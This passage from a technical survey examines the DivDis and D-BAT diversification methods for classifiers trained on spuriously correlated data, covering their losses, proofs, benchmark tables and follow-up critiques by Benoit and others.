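The prior may have helped too. Only 23% of the source images show waterbirds, while a background head would predict "waterbird" for about half of the unlabeled images. If the prior matched the source frequencies, the third term would therefore have penalized the background rule, which is a hint about which rule is wrong. Most of the gain must have another cause, though, because DivDis did nearly as well without the third term:

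| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds-CC | CelebA-CC-1 | CelebA-CC-2 | CelebA-CC-3 | CelebA-CC-4 | MultiNLI-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis without the third term | 77.5 | 85.9 | 69.3 | 62.0 | 67.4 | 67.6 |
| DivDis | 82.4 | 85.6 | 68.5 | 67.1 | 73.5 | 71.5 |

The third term improved results by four to six points on four tasks and made little difference on the other two. On Waterbirds-CC and MultiNLI-CC, the gain was about as large as the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues call the term optional. They also tried several values of the prior on the Waterbirds benchmark, and a ratio as low as 0.1 still gave a worst-group accuracy of nearly 80%.

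DivDis exceeded 75% on MNIST-CIFAR. Digits and vehicles were paired at random in the unlabeled images for that experiment, so it also met the condition of the hand calculation.

A harder test joins four small pictures into one image, one each from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers. All four match the label in training but vary independently in the unlabeled data. For each kind of picture, Lee and colleagues report the accuracy of the head or model that predicted it best.

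| Accuracy (%) | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Teney and colleagues, 16 models | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 |

Four heads could in principle each learn a different picture, but the best head for the CIFAR-10 photograph did little better than guessing. If the label were meant to record the photograph, DivDis would have failed even with a perfect choice of head. The 16 separate models from Teney and colleagues did somewhat better on the photograph but were still well below the upper bound. When the researchers doubled the width and height of the images, those models could classify only the MNIST digit, while DivDis with four heads scored about the same as before.

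### Chest X-rays and tissue slides

Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on the NIH collection of X-rays, with chest drains as the spurious attribute. For the unlabeled data they sampled validation images so that half showed a drain, which requires knowing which images show one. For patients without a drain, the AUC rose from 0.717 with ERM to 0.737. For patients with a drain it was almost unchanged, at 0.902 against 0.904. The chosen head seems to rely a little more on the lungs, but the gap between the two groups remains large.

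The DivDis paper's largest experiment uses Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph node tissue from five Dutch hospitals. The task is to detect tumor tissue in images from a hospital absent from the training data. No known spurious attribute always matches the label, but hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and a classifier may rely on details that don't carry over to the new hospital. DivDis reached an accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for Noisy Student, the best of the five other methods. Noisy Student trains a network on labels that an earlier network assigned to the unlabeled images.

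The figures for the other methods come from *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021), which also reports results for two approaches that Lee and colleagues left out. Pretraining on the unlabeled images with SwAV gave 91.4%, slightly higher than DivDis. ERM with random changes to the training images, such as shifts in color, gave 82.0%, higher than four of the five methods in the DivDis comparison.

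The methods also used different data. Sagawa and colleagues gave theirs unlabeled images from the test hospital, while DivDis used unlabeled images from a fourth hospital that appears in neither the labeled training data nor the test data. That should have made the task harder for DivDis, but DivDis normally uses 16 target labels to choose a head.

It is also unclear why independence should help here. Sagawa and colleagues expect about 95% of the unlabeled images to show normal tissue, compared with half of the labeled ones. If the prior were even, a perfectly accurate head would have a loss of 0.49 under the third term. Lee and colleagues list their settings for most datasets but not for this one, so the prior they used is unknown.

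### Ordinary Waterbirds and CelebA

DivDis did less well on ordinary CelebA, where the label is whether a person has blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports 47.2% for ordinary training (ERM), 81.1% for JTT and 88.9% for group DRO, all tuned on worst-group accuracy. DivDis improved on ERM by about 8 points, compared with 34 for JTT.

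JTT had an advantage here because the training set contained exceptions to the spurious correlation. Images of blond men make up 0.9% of the set, and Liu and colleagues found 94.7% of them in JTT's error set. DivDis gives those images no extra weight, and its penalty may not help much either. If the unlabeled images have a similar makeup, only about 9 in 1,000 show a blond man, so a head can misclassify all of them with little effect on its mutual information with the other head.

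On ordinary Waterbirds, DivDis scored 85.6%, about the same as JTT's 86.7%. Again, the unlabeled Waterbirds images contain many exceptions of both kinds.

### Can the source data determine the settings?

JTT loses much of its accuracy when tuned without group labels. Lee and colleagues claim that DivDis avoids this problem because labeled source data alone are enough to choose $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. They trained DivDis on ordinary Waterbirds with values of $\lambda_1$ from 1 to 1,000 and of $\lambda_2$ from 0.1 to 100. For each combination, they measured average accuracy on held-out source data and both average and worst-group accuracy on target data. Settings that did well on one measure tended to do well on the others, and a similar experiment on CelebA showed the same pattern.

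They also compared DivDis with JTT under two ways of tuning:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 85.6 | 81.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |

DivDis lost only 5 points on Waterbirds and none on CelebA when tuned without group labels, which is good evidence that it is less sensitive to tuning than JTT. But as Lee and colleagues point out, "average" for DivDis means average accuracy on labeled *target* data. The table therefore doesn't test tuning on source data, and the evidence for that claim is the pattern across settings.

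That pattern comes from datasets with minority examples. In ordinary Waterbirds, these examples make the source accuracy of a head that recognizes birds slightly higher than that of one that recognizes backgrounds. Under complete correlation, this difference disappears. With $\lambda_1 = 0$, both heads would probably learn the background and classify every source image correctly. No other setting could have higher source accuracy, even one that produces a perfect bird head.

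Source accuracy can still show when the penalty is too strong for the heads to fit the labels, but not when it is too weak. The experiment also didn't test any $\lambda_1$ below 1. The right strength seems to vary between tasks, since Lee and colleagues used $\lambda_1 = 10$ for the image tasks with complete correlation and 1,000 for MultiNLI-CC. Checking whether the heads disagree on held-out unlabeled images would expose a penalty that is too weak. However, two heads can disagree on many images without either having learned to recognize birds.

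## D-BAT: training classifiers to disagree as much as possible

DivDis trains heads whose predictions are independent. D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) goes further by training a second classifier to disagree with the first on as many unlabeled images as possible, while both fit the source data. Pagliardini and colleagues released the method in 2022 and presented it at ICLR in 2023. They derive it from a bound on how wrong the first classifier could be on the target data.

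### From an unknown error to a second classifier

Let $f_1$ be an ordinary classifier trained on the source data, and let $f^*$ give the correct label for every target image. Write $L_T(f,g)$ for the share of target images that $f$ and $g$ label differently. The target error of $f_1$ is then $L_T(f_1,f^*)$, which nobody can compute without target labels. The derivation replaces it with something that needs only unlabeled images:

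1. Let $\mathcal{F}_S$ be the set of all functions that fit the source data as well as possible. Under complete correlation, it contains both the bird rule and the background rule.
2. Assume that at least one function in $\mathcal{F}_S$ is also correct on the target data. It gives the same target labels as $f^*$, so $f_1$ disagrees with it exactly as often as with $f^*$.
3. This disagreement can't be larger than the largest disagreement between $f_1$ and any member of $\mathcal{F}_S$. Therefore

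$$L_T(f_1,f^*) \le \max_{f_2 \in \mathcal{F}_S} L_T(f_1,f_2).$$

4. Train a second classifier $f_2$ to reach that maximum.

Suppose $f_1$ follows the background and the four combinations of bird and background are equally common in the unlabeled images. Of the other rules that fit the source data, the "either" and "both" rules each disagree with $f_1$ on a quarter of the images, and the bird rule disagrees on half. The bound is therefore 50%, which the bird rule reaches and which equals the true error of the background rule.

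Step 2 requires one function to be optimal on both distributions. This would not hold if, for example, one hospital recorded very small lung collapses as pneumothorax and another didn't. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that without such a function, there would be no reason to expect a classifier to generalize to the target data.

The inequality limits the error of $f_1$ but not the error of $f_2$. For example, if the label actually meant "a waterbird or water", D-BAT would still pick the bird rule as its second classifier after the background rule, and each rule would be wrong on a quarter of the images.

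The bound also depends on how flexible $f_2$ is. As with DivDis, a function that can distinguish source images from unlabeled ones, for example by the camera used, could reverse the background rule only on the unlabeled images. The maximum would then be 100%, which is uninformative because it is a valid bound for any classifier.

The derivation adapts the *discrepancy* between two distributions, a concept from domain adaptation theory. The discrepancy is also a maximum over functions, but those functions need not fit the source data. Requiring them to fit makes the bound tighter. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a similar maximum to estimate how badly a classifier could perform on unlabeled data. They consider only linear functions of a network's learned features, and report that their bound held in nearly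 all of their tests.

That restriction makes it harder for $f_2$ to use a difference in cameras, but when the correlation is complete, the learned features may contain little information about the bird. D-BAT trains a whole separate network as its second classifier, so $f_2$ can learn features that $f_1$ ignored, but it can also learn to recognize the camera.

### The agreement penalty

The maximum in the bound counts images, and a count has no useful gradient. D-BAT therefore minimizes a smooth measure of agreement. With two classes, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the two classifiers assign to class 1 for an unlabeled image. The penalty for that image is

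$$A = -\ln\big[\,p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\,\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that the classifiers would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. If the first classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.99, the penalty takes these values:

| Second classifier's probability for class 1 | Probability of different labels | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
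| 0.99 | 0.0198 | 3.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.9802 | 0.02 |

Most of the penalty disappears once the second classifier's prediction reaches $p_2 = 0.5$. Moving from there to the opposite of the first classifier's prediction lowers the penalty by only another 0.67. If the first classifier predicts $p_1 = 0.5$, the penalty is 0.69 whatever the second one predicts, so that image has no influence on training.

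Training has two stages:

1. Train $f_1$ with ERM and then leave it fixed.
2. Train $f_2$ from a random starting point to minimize its average classification loss on the source data plus $\alpha$ times its average penalty on the unlabeled data.

To build a larger ensemble, D-BAT trains each new classifier with a penalty averaged over all the earlier ones. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both classifiers at once, as DivDis does, but found it unstable. On a two-dimensional toy problem, it produced two fairly complicated boundaries instead of the simple one that ERM finds. They want to keep the simple boundary because nobody knows in advance which feature is spurious, and the simplest rule may be the right one.

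With more than two classes, D-BAT takes the class that one of the two classifiers predicts, treats all the others as a single class, and applies the same formula. Pagliardini and colleagues report that using either classifier's prediction works well.

Grouping the classes this way can lower the penalty even when both classifiers predict the same class. Suppose the first classifier gives the digit 0 a probability of 0.99, and the second gives it 0.4 and splits the rest evenly between 1 and 2. Both predict 0, but if the grouping uses the first classifier's prediction, the penalty is 0.51, lower than the 0.69 for an even split between two classes. Rosenfeld and Garg call D-BAT's multi-class loss unsuitable because minimizing it doesn't correspond to maximizing the number of different predictions, and because it isn't convex, which makes it harder to optimize.

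### Why the theorem needs new combinations

Theorem 3.1 in the D-BAT paper shows that, in an idealized case, the penalty makes the second classifier use a new feature. For the bird images, let $c$ be 1 for a water background and 0 for land, and let $s$ be 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. In the source data, $c$, $s$ and the label always match, and the two matching combinations are equally common. The first classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of $c$, so it uses only the background. By the theorem, the second classifier gives it a probability of $s$, so it uses only the bird.

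The proof checks each combination:

1. On waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the second classifier has to match the source labels. It gives "waterbird" a probability of 1 and 0 respectively.
2. On a landbird on water, the first classifier is certain of "waterbird". The penalty is smallest, at zero, when the second is certain of "landbird".
3. On a waterbird on land, the first is certain of "landbird", so the second should be certain of "waterbird".
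4. In all four cases, the second classifier's answer is the type of bird.

Only steps 2 and 3 use unlabeled images, and the proof gives these two combinations a weight of one half each, which leaves no weight for unlabeled images with familiar combinations. If an unlabeled image showed a waterbird on water, the second classifier would have to agree with the first to fit the source labels, and the penalty for agreeing with complete certainty is $-\ln 0$, which is infinite. The theorem therefore requires a mix rate of 1. Similarly, Benoit and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers on a toy problem, D-BAT recovers the intended classifier when every unlabeled point is an exception.

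With familiar combinations in the unlabeled data, the two parts of the loss pull in opposite directions. Let $w$ be a familiar combination's share of the source data and $u$ its share of the unlabeled data, and suppose $f_1$ is certain of the source label. If $f_2$ gives that label a probability of $q$, this combination contributes

$$-w \ln q - \alpha u \ln(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q = w/(w+\alpha u)$. With two equal groups in the source data and four in the unlabeled data, $w = 1/2$ and $u = 1/4$. At $\alpha = 1$, the second classifier gives the correct label a probability of 2/3. At $\alpha = 4$ the probability is only 1/3, so the classifier gets the source images wrong. A smaller $\alpha$ would still produce the bird rule in this idealized case, only with less confidence on the familiar combinations. A real network can't adjust its answer to each combination separately, so the conflict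 may also affect which features it learns.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, point out that D-BAT has no formal guarantee that minimizing its smooth loss also gives the best trade-off between actual errors on the source data and actual disagreements on the unlabeled data. By the formula above, minimizing the loss does give the best trade-off when there are two classes and the first classifier is always certain, because agreeing is the better choice when $w > \alpha u$, which is exactly when $q$ is above one half.

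Marchant and colleagues propose the loss $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the second classifier's probability for the label that the first one predicts. D-BAT's penalty reduces to this when the first classifier is certain and its prediction defines the grouping. They state that the loss has the guarantee for any number of classes, but this does not appear to hold for three. If $\alpha u = 1.5w$, disagreeing is the better choice and the loss is smallest at $q = 0.4$. The loss is the same however the remaining 0.6 is split between the other two classes, and if each gets 0.3, both classifiers predict the same class.

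In practice the loss seems to work well with many classes. Marchant and colleagues compared it with the loss Rosenfeld and Garg proposed to replace D-BAT's and similar losses. D-BAT's $-\ln(1-p)$ led to larger disagreement in almost 80% of the 130 combinations of models and changes in data.

### Disagreement or independence?

Pagliardini and colleagues compare their penalty with the mutual information in DivDis and conclude that mutual information is "theoretically the wrong measure to use". One of their reasons is that D-BAT's penalty is a sum over images, so it makes sense even for a single image, while mutual information describes a whole collection. Lee and colleagues estimate mutual information from batches, and the estimate for a batch of one image would always be zero.

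Pagliardini and colleagues chose to maximize disagreement rather than minimize mutual information mainly because of an experiment. It was modeled on the DivDis paper's example of points in a square, where the source classes fill two opposite quadrants. They fixed the first classifier's boundary as horizontal and rotated the second's through the other boundaries that fit the source data. Disagreement was highest when the second boundary was vertical, and so used the other coordinate, but mutual information was lowest when it was diagonal.

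They had placed unlabeled points only in the two new quadrants, however, while those of Lee and colleagues cover all four. That changes the result for mutual information:

| Unlabeled points | Second boundary | Disagreement | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two new quadrants | Vertical | 100% | 0.69 |
| Two new quadrants | Diagonal | 50% | 0 |
| All four quadrants | Vertical | 50% | 0 |
| All four quadrants | Diagonal | 25% | 0.13 |

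Mutual information favors the vertical boundary when the points cover all four quadrants, so the experiment shows only that mutual information is the wrong measure for one kind of unlabeled data. Disagreement favors the vertical boundary in both cases, as long as the comparison includes only boundaries that fit the source data. D-BAT's training loss doesn't strictly enforce that condition, because it allows lower source accuracy in exchange for more disagreement. As Lee and colleagues object, a high disagreement score also doesn't prove that the second classifier uses a new feature.

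### Results

In three of the six datasets in the D-BAT paper, the spurious attribute always matches the label in training. In Colored MNIST, each of the ten digits has its own color, and the label is meant to record the digit. The other two datasets join MNIST images with images from Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, and the MNIST digit is the spurious attribute. In the test images, the color or the MNIST digit is random.

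Pagliardini and colleagues first used unlabeled images from the test distribution and then images from elsewhere. The table gives accuracy over the whole test set, not worst-group accuracy, for the better of D-BAT's two classifiers:

| Test accuracy (%) | ERM | D-BAT, unlabeled data from the test distribution | ERM, second setting | D-BAT, unlabeled data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 12.3 | 90.2 | 27.1 | 90.1 |
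| MNIST with Fashion-MNIST | 52.9 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 89.0 |
| MNIST with CIFAR-10 | 50.0 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.3 | 88.8 |

ERM's accuracy was close to chance on the three datasets with complete correlation, so it had learned almost nothing but the simple feature. The second classifier learned something else. Its 73.3% accuracy on MNIST with CIFAR-10 is close to DivDis's result on the same kind of images.

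None of these experiments quite meets the theorem's condition. When each photograph is paired with a random 0 or 1, half of the unlabeled images show a pairing already seen in training. Colored MNIST comes closer, because a color chosen at random from ten matches the digit's training color only a tenth of the time.

For the second setting, the researchers removed digits 5 to 9 from Colored MNIST's training and test sets and used them, in random colors, as unlabeled data. The ERM score is higher because guessing among the remaining five digits gives 20%. For the joined pictures, they replaced the coats, dresses, cars and trucks in the unlabeled data with other categories, such as frogs and cats. D-BAT's gain over ERM on MNIST with CIFAR-10 fell from 23 points to 8.

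D-BAT's gains there are surprising because a second classifier can get a very low penalty without learning anything useful about cars and trucks. Suppose each unlabeled image pairs a frog with a 0 or a 1 at random, and the first classifier gives either car or truck a probability of 0.99, depending on the digit. A second classifier that uses only the photograph can't predict which class that is. If it confidently classifies every frog as a car, it agrees with the first half the time and has an average penalty of 1.97. If it gives both classes equal probability for frogs, the penalty is 0.69. A classifier that detects the frog and reverses the digit rule has a penalty of only 0.02. The gains suggest that the new feature was often easier for the networks to learn than this reversal, much more so with clothes than with vehicles.

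Pagliardini and colleagues also compared D-BAT with the input-gradient method of Teney and colleagues on images with a 0 or 1 above a 7 or 9. With some settings, the input-gradient method's two classifiers learned neither digit well. With others, they stayed accurate on the source data but hardly used the bottom digit. D-BAT's second classifier learned the bottom digit without losing accuracy on the source data. Two classifiers may be too few for a fair test, since Teney and colleagues trained up to 96.

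### Waterbirds, Office-Home and Camelyon17

In the other three datasets, no spurious attribute is known to always match the label. The Waterbirds training set is the ordinary version, which includes exceptions to the correlation, and D-BAT improved on ERM by less than 3 points. Office-Home contains pictures of 65 kinds of everyday objects in four styles. When trained on product photographs and clip art and tested on ordinary photographs, D-BAT did no better than ERM, given the variation between runs.

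The largest gain was on Camelyon17, the collection of tissue slides from different hospitals. With unlabeled images from the test hospital, D-BAT reached 93.1%, compared with 91.4% for SwAV pretraining. With unlabeled images from another hospital, it reached 88.8%, compared with 90.4% for DivDis. Averaging the predictions of D-BAT's two classifiers gave 91.9% in the first setting and 85.9% in the second, both lower than the better classifier alone.

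It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from disagreement. Pagliardini and colleagues tried six values of $\alpha$ on Camelyon17, and the smallest, $10^{-6}$, worked best. At that strength, an unlabeled image on which both classifiers are 99% certain of the same class adds about 0.000004 to the loss. A source image whose correct label gets 99% probability adds 0.01, about 2,500 times as much. The penalty could still matter late in training, when the source loss is close to zero. The gain may instead come from simply passing images from the new hospital through the network. Networks like the ResNet-50 used here normally keep running averages for rescaling their internal signals, and these can adapt to new images without any labels. Training with the same images and $\alpha = 0$ would help to separate the two explanations, but zero isn't among the values the paper lists for tuning.

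### Which labels chose the better classifier

The table gives the accuracy of the better of D-BAT's two classifiers. Source accuracy can't identify the better one under complete correlation because both fit the source data. Pagliardini and colleagues chose it by accuracy on labeled validation images. For Colored MNIST and the joined pictures, the color or digit was random in these images, as in the test set, so they included labeled examples of the combinations missing from training.

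On these three datasets, one classifier was near chance and the other was usually far above it, so a few labels would probably have been enough to choose between them. The results show that the second classifier learned the intended feature, but using it in practice would still require labels or some other way to identify it.

On Waterbirds, Office-Home and Camelyon17, the researchers also used labels to choose $\alpha$ and the other settings, based on the average validation accuracy of the two classifiers. This second use probably needs more labels than the first. The Waterbirds validation images have an even mix of backgrounds, and D-BAT also used them as its unlabeled training data, so the researchers had labels for the images they treated as unlabeled. For Camelyon17, the validation images came from a different hospital than the test images, which is more realistic.

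The choice of $\alpha$ matters because the best value ranged from 1 to $10^{-6}$ across the experiments. Pagliardini and colleagues give two reasons for this variation. Larger networks can more easily disagree without learning a new feature, so they need a weaker penalty. And if the unlabeled data resemble the source data, the first classifier may already be right about most of them, and a strong penalty then forces the second one to make mistakes.

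### Telling the two collections apart

The main limitation Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge is that D-BAT fails to learn a new feature when the network can more easily tell source images from unlabeled ones. If only the unlabeled photographs are slightly blurred, for example, the second classifier can follow the background rule on sharp images and reverse it on blurred ones. This minimizes its loss, but it still makes the same mistakes as the first classifier on sharp images of waterbirds on land.

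The blur-based classifier can even have a lower loss than the bird rule, because the bird rule is penalized for agreeing with the background rule on unlabeled images with familiar combinations, and the blur-based classifier isn't. If the unlabeled images came from the same cameras and processing steps as the source images, the blur shortcut would be harder to learn, but the bird rule would still be penalized on familiar combinations.

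Pagliardini and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried D-BAT without separate unlabeled data. Instead, they moved training points slightly to places where the classifiers could disagree. This let D-BAT learn a second boundary on a two-dimensional toy problem, but it didn't work for deep networks on images. A tiny change to an image can alter a network's prediction, so two networks can nearly always be made to disagree without using different features.

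### Disagreement as a sign of uncertainty

Disagreement can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. If one classifier gives a class a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, their average is 0.5, which correctly indicates uncertainty. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the second classifier learned a useful feature or just learned to recognize unlabeled images.

Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five classes as unlabeled data, and then tested them on images from CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles often gave their predicted class a probability above 0.9, although none of the five classes was correct. With D-BAT, most of these probabilities were below 0.7. Its accuracy on the five labeled classes was 91.2%, compared with 92% for ordinary ensembles.

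A later experiment with a different penalty supports the idea of training classifiers to disagree. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) worked with satellite images and spiking networks, whose units communicate by discrete pulses. They trained several heads on one fixed network to classify clean images correctly and to disagree on blurred copies, which required no extra data. These heads detected unfamiliar images better than heads trained only to classify. Three such networks with five heads each matched or beat an ensemble of five full networks on two of the test collections, with about 38% fewer parameters.

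## Tests of DivDis and D-BAT with other unlabeled data and other networks

The papers that introduced DivDis and D-BAT mostly report results for each dataset with one network and one or two kinds of unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues (ICLR 2024) varied both. Using the code published with each method, they found that unsuitable unlabeled data could lower accuracy by up to 30 points, and that switching from the best network to the second best could lower it by up to 20.

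In their analysis, an oracle that knows the true labels picks the best of the trained classifiers, so a person choosing with a few labels could match the resulting figures but not beat them.

### Mutual information at other mix rates

When the four combinations of bird and background are equally common in the unlabeled data, the mix rate is 0.5 and the bird and background rules have a mutual information of zero. Now let the mix rate be any number $m$, and suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common both among the familiar combinations and among the exceptions. The two rules agree on a share $1-m$ of the images, and their mutual information is

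$$I = \ln 2 + m \ln m + (1-m)\ln(1-m).$$

This is zero only at $m = 0.5$. The table compares it with the lowest value possible for a classifier that fits the source data when the other head follows the background.

| Mix rate | Mutual information of bird and background rules | Lowest possible with the background rule | Exceptions that the lowest-scoring classifier gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 100% |
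| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 50% |

At a mix rate of 0.75, a set of 1,000 unlabeled images has 250 with familiar combinations and 750 exceptions. A head that is independent of the background rule has to agree with it on 500 images. It already agrees on the 250 familiar ones because it fits the source data, so it also has to repeat the background rule's mistakes on 250 of the exceptions. DivDis penalizes the bird rule for getting those 250 images right.

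At mix rates below 0.5, the bird rule still gives the lowest penalty when paired with a background head. At a mix rate of 0.1, any head that fits the source data agrees with the background rule on at least the 900 familiar images, so it can't be independent of that rule. It comes closest to independence by disagreeing on all 100 exceptions, as the bird rule does. But the penalty favors the bird rule less strongly than it does at 0.5. Two background heads have a mutual information of 0.69 at every mix rate, and turning one of them into a bird head lowers the penalty by 0.33 at a mix rate of 0.1, compared with 0.69 at 0.5.

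D-BAT rewards disagreement on every unlabeled image, which suits a mix rate of 1. At lower mix rates, its penalty conflicts with the source labels on familiar images, and the outcome depends on the penalty's weight $\alpha$. If the first classifier is always certain and the second can adjust its answer to each combination separately, the second still favors the correct label on familiar images only when

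$$\alpha < \frac{1}{1-m}.$$

The limit is 4 at a mix rate of 0.75, 2 at 0.5 and about 1.1 at 0.1. There is no limit at a mix rate of 1.

### Proposition 1 and its proof

Benoit and colleagues analyze the same conflict in the DivDis paper's example of points in a square, using only straight boundaries through the center. The correct boundary is again vertical. They assume that the first classifier has learned the horizontal boundary, which corresponds to the background rule. At a mix rate of 1, the unlabeled points fill only the two new quadrants, and at 0.5 they fill all four.

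To compare only the two penalties, they train both methods one classifier at a time. They call this version of DivDis *DivDis-Seq*. Proposition 1 gives the second classifier that each method finds:

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct boundary | Diagonal boundary |
| 0.5 | Horizontal boundary with its labels reversed | Correct boundary |

The DivDis-Seq column results from requiring the second classifier to agree with the first on half of the unlabeled points. At a mix rate of 0.5, the vertical boundary meets this requirement. At 0.75, the boundary has to lean about 34 degrees from vertical, and the second classifier labels five sixths of the square correctly. At 1, the boundary leans 45 degrees and the classifier labels three quarters of the square correctly, no better than with the diagonal boundary that ordinary training tends to find.

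D-BAT's solution at a mix rate of 0.5 is strange, because the reversed horizontal boundary mislabels every source point. The proof reaches this solution as follows:

1. Every classifier is completely certain of its predictions.
2. The correct classifier agrees with the first one on the unlabeled points in the two familiar quadrants, so its penalty is infinite.
3. The reversed classifier disagrees with the first one everywhere, so its penalty is zero.
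4. D-BAT therefore chooses the reversed classifier, whatever its source loss and whatever the value of $\alpha$.

Step 4 does not follow if the source loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice. The reversed classifier assigns zero probability to the correct label of every source point, so its source loss is infinite too. Both candidates then have infinite total loss, and the proof gives no reason to prefer either. The step would be valid for a bounded source loss, such as the error rate.

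Benoit and colleagues acknowledge that the reversed classifier doesn't minimize the source loss. They add that when classifiers aren't fully certain, the result holds only if $\alpha$ is large enough. This qualified statement is more accurate, because in the idealized calculation above, D-BAT mislabels the familiar combinations at a mix rate of 0.5 only if $\alpha$ is greater than 2.

The proof also conflicts with the proposition's claim that D-BAT's boundary rotates gradually as the mix rate falls from 1 to 0.5. By the reasoning in steps 2 and 3, even a few familiar points would make the penalty infinite, and the solution would jump to the reversed classifier. The authors note this jump and base the claim of gradual rotation on their experiments.

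In those experiments, the boundaries of linear classifiers trained on 500 labeled and 5,000 unlabeled points moved as the proposition describes. A small neural network showed the same pattern. At mix rates of 0.75 and 0.5, D-BAT's second network misclassified part of the source data, while DivDis-Seq's did not. The original DivDis, which trains both heads together, also found the correct boundary at a mix rate of 0.5 and missed it at 1.

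### Joined pictures and celebrity faces

Benoit and colleagues then varied the mix rate of the unlabeled images on MNIST-CIFAR, where each image joins a picture of a digit with one of a vehicle. They used LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s, and always tested it on images in which digit and vehicle were uncorrelated.

D-BAT was most accurate at a mix rate of 1, and both versions of DivDis were most accurate at 0.5. Each method's accuracy dropped by up to 30 points away from its best mix rate. As expected, all of them fell to chance as the mix rate approached zero. Results were similar with digits joined to coats and dresses.

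The penalties in this sweep were strong, with a weight of 5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis. By the formula above, a weight of 5 is too large for D-BAT at any mix rate below 0.8. However, choosing the best weight separately for each mix rate, using labeled validation images without the correlation, did not change the pattern. Larger weights generally gave higher accuracy. A weak penalty avoids the conflict with the source labels, but it probably also does too little to stop the network from using the digit.

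The effect was much smaller on photographs of celebrities. This test used hair color as the label and gender as the spurious attribute, a pair that isn't among the four CelebA-CC tasks in the DivDis paper.

| Average test accuracy (%) | Mix rate 1 | Mix rate 0.5 | Mix rate 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
| DivDis-Seq | 84.8 | 86.1 | 73.2 |

Each method was again most accurate at the mix rate that suits its penalty, but by less than two points. At a mix rate of 1, which should favor D-BAT, the two methods were equally accurate. Having some exceptions in the unlabeled data mattered far more, since both methods lost at least eight points at a mix rate of zero. These figures are average accuracies, and the differences in worst-group accuracy could be larger.

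Benoit and colleagues suggest collecting unlabeled data with a suitable mix rate, or combining the two penalties according to an estimate of that rate. Either would require some knowledge of the spurious attribute. The obvious way to estimate the mix rate is to label a sample for both the intended feature and the spurious attribute, but anyone who can do that already has labeled exceptions and could use them directly to train or choose a classifier. ACE, a later diversification method, instead requires disagreement on only part of the unlabeled data.

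### Diverse classifiers that are all wrong

Even with a suitable mix rate, disagreement alone doesn't lead to the intended feature. Suppose there are two new images, both of waterbirds on land, and write 1 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird". The true labels are (1,1). Consider three classifiers that fit the source data and give these answers:

| Classifier | First image | Second image | Correct |
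|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |

A and B disagree on both images, and C disagrees with each of them on one. No pair agrees on more than half of the images, so the set is diverse by this measure. But none of the three is right more than half the time, so an oracle choosing one of them could do no better than guessing.

Proposition 2 extends this to larger collections. For $N$ unlabeled images with two possible labels, there is a set of $2N-1$ classifiers in which no two agree on more than half of the images and none is more than 50% accurate. Benoit and colleagues construct the set with a *Hadamard code*, a list of $2N$ strings of $N$ zeros and ones in which any two strings differ in at least half of their positions. They flip the same positions in every string so that one string matches the true labels, which doesn't change how many positions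 any two strings differ in. Each of the other $2N-1$ strings therefore differs from the true labels in at least half of its positions, and these strings are the classifiers' predictions.

The proposition as stated is false for some values of $N$, because the code it requires doesn't always exist. With three images, it requires five strings of length three in which any two differ in at least two positions, but at most four such strings exist. This error barely affects the argument, since three wrong but diverse classifiers are still possible in that case.

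The two-image example doesn't quite apply to DivDis, because classifier C always gives the same answer and DivDis's third loss term discourages that. An example with four images avoids this problem. If the true labels are (1,1,0,0), one head can answer (1,0,1,0) and the other (1,0,0,1). Each head predicts both labels equally often, and their predictions are independent, so DivDis doesn't penalize them if the prior is even, although each is right on only two of the four images.

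Proposition 2 shows that such classifiers exist if the network can represent any labeling of the unlabeled data. It doesn't show that training will find them. There are $2^{1199}$ ways to assign two labels to 1,199 unlabeled bird images, so a method that trains a few classifiers can't cover them all. It can succeed only if the network tends to learn useful labelings.

### Natural features that are still the wrong ones

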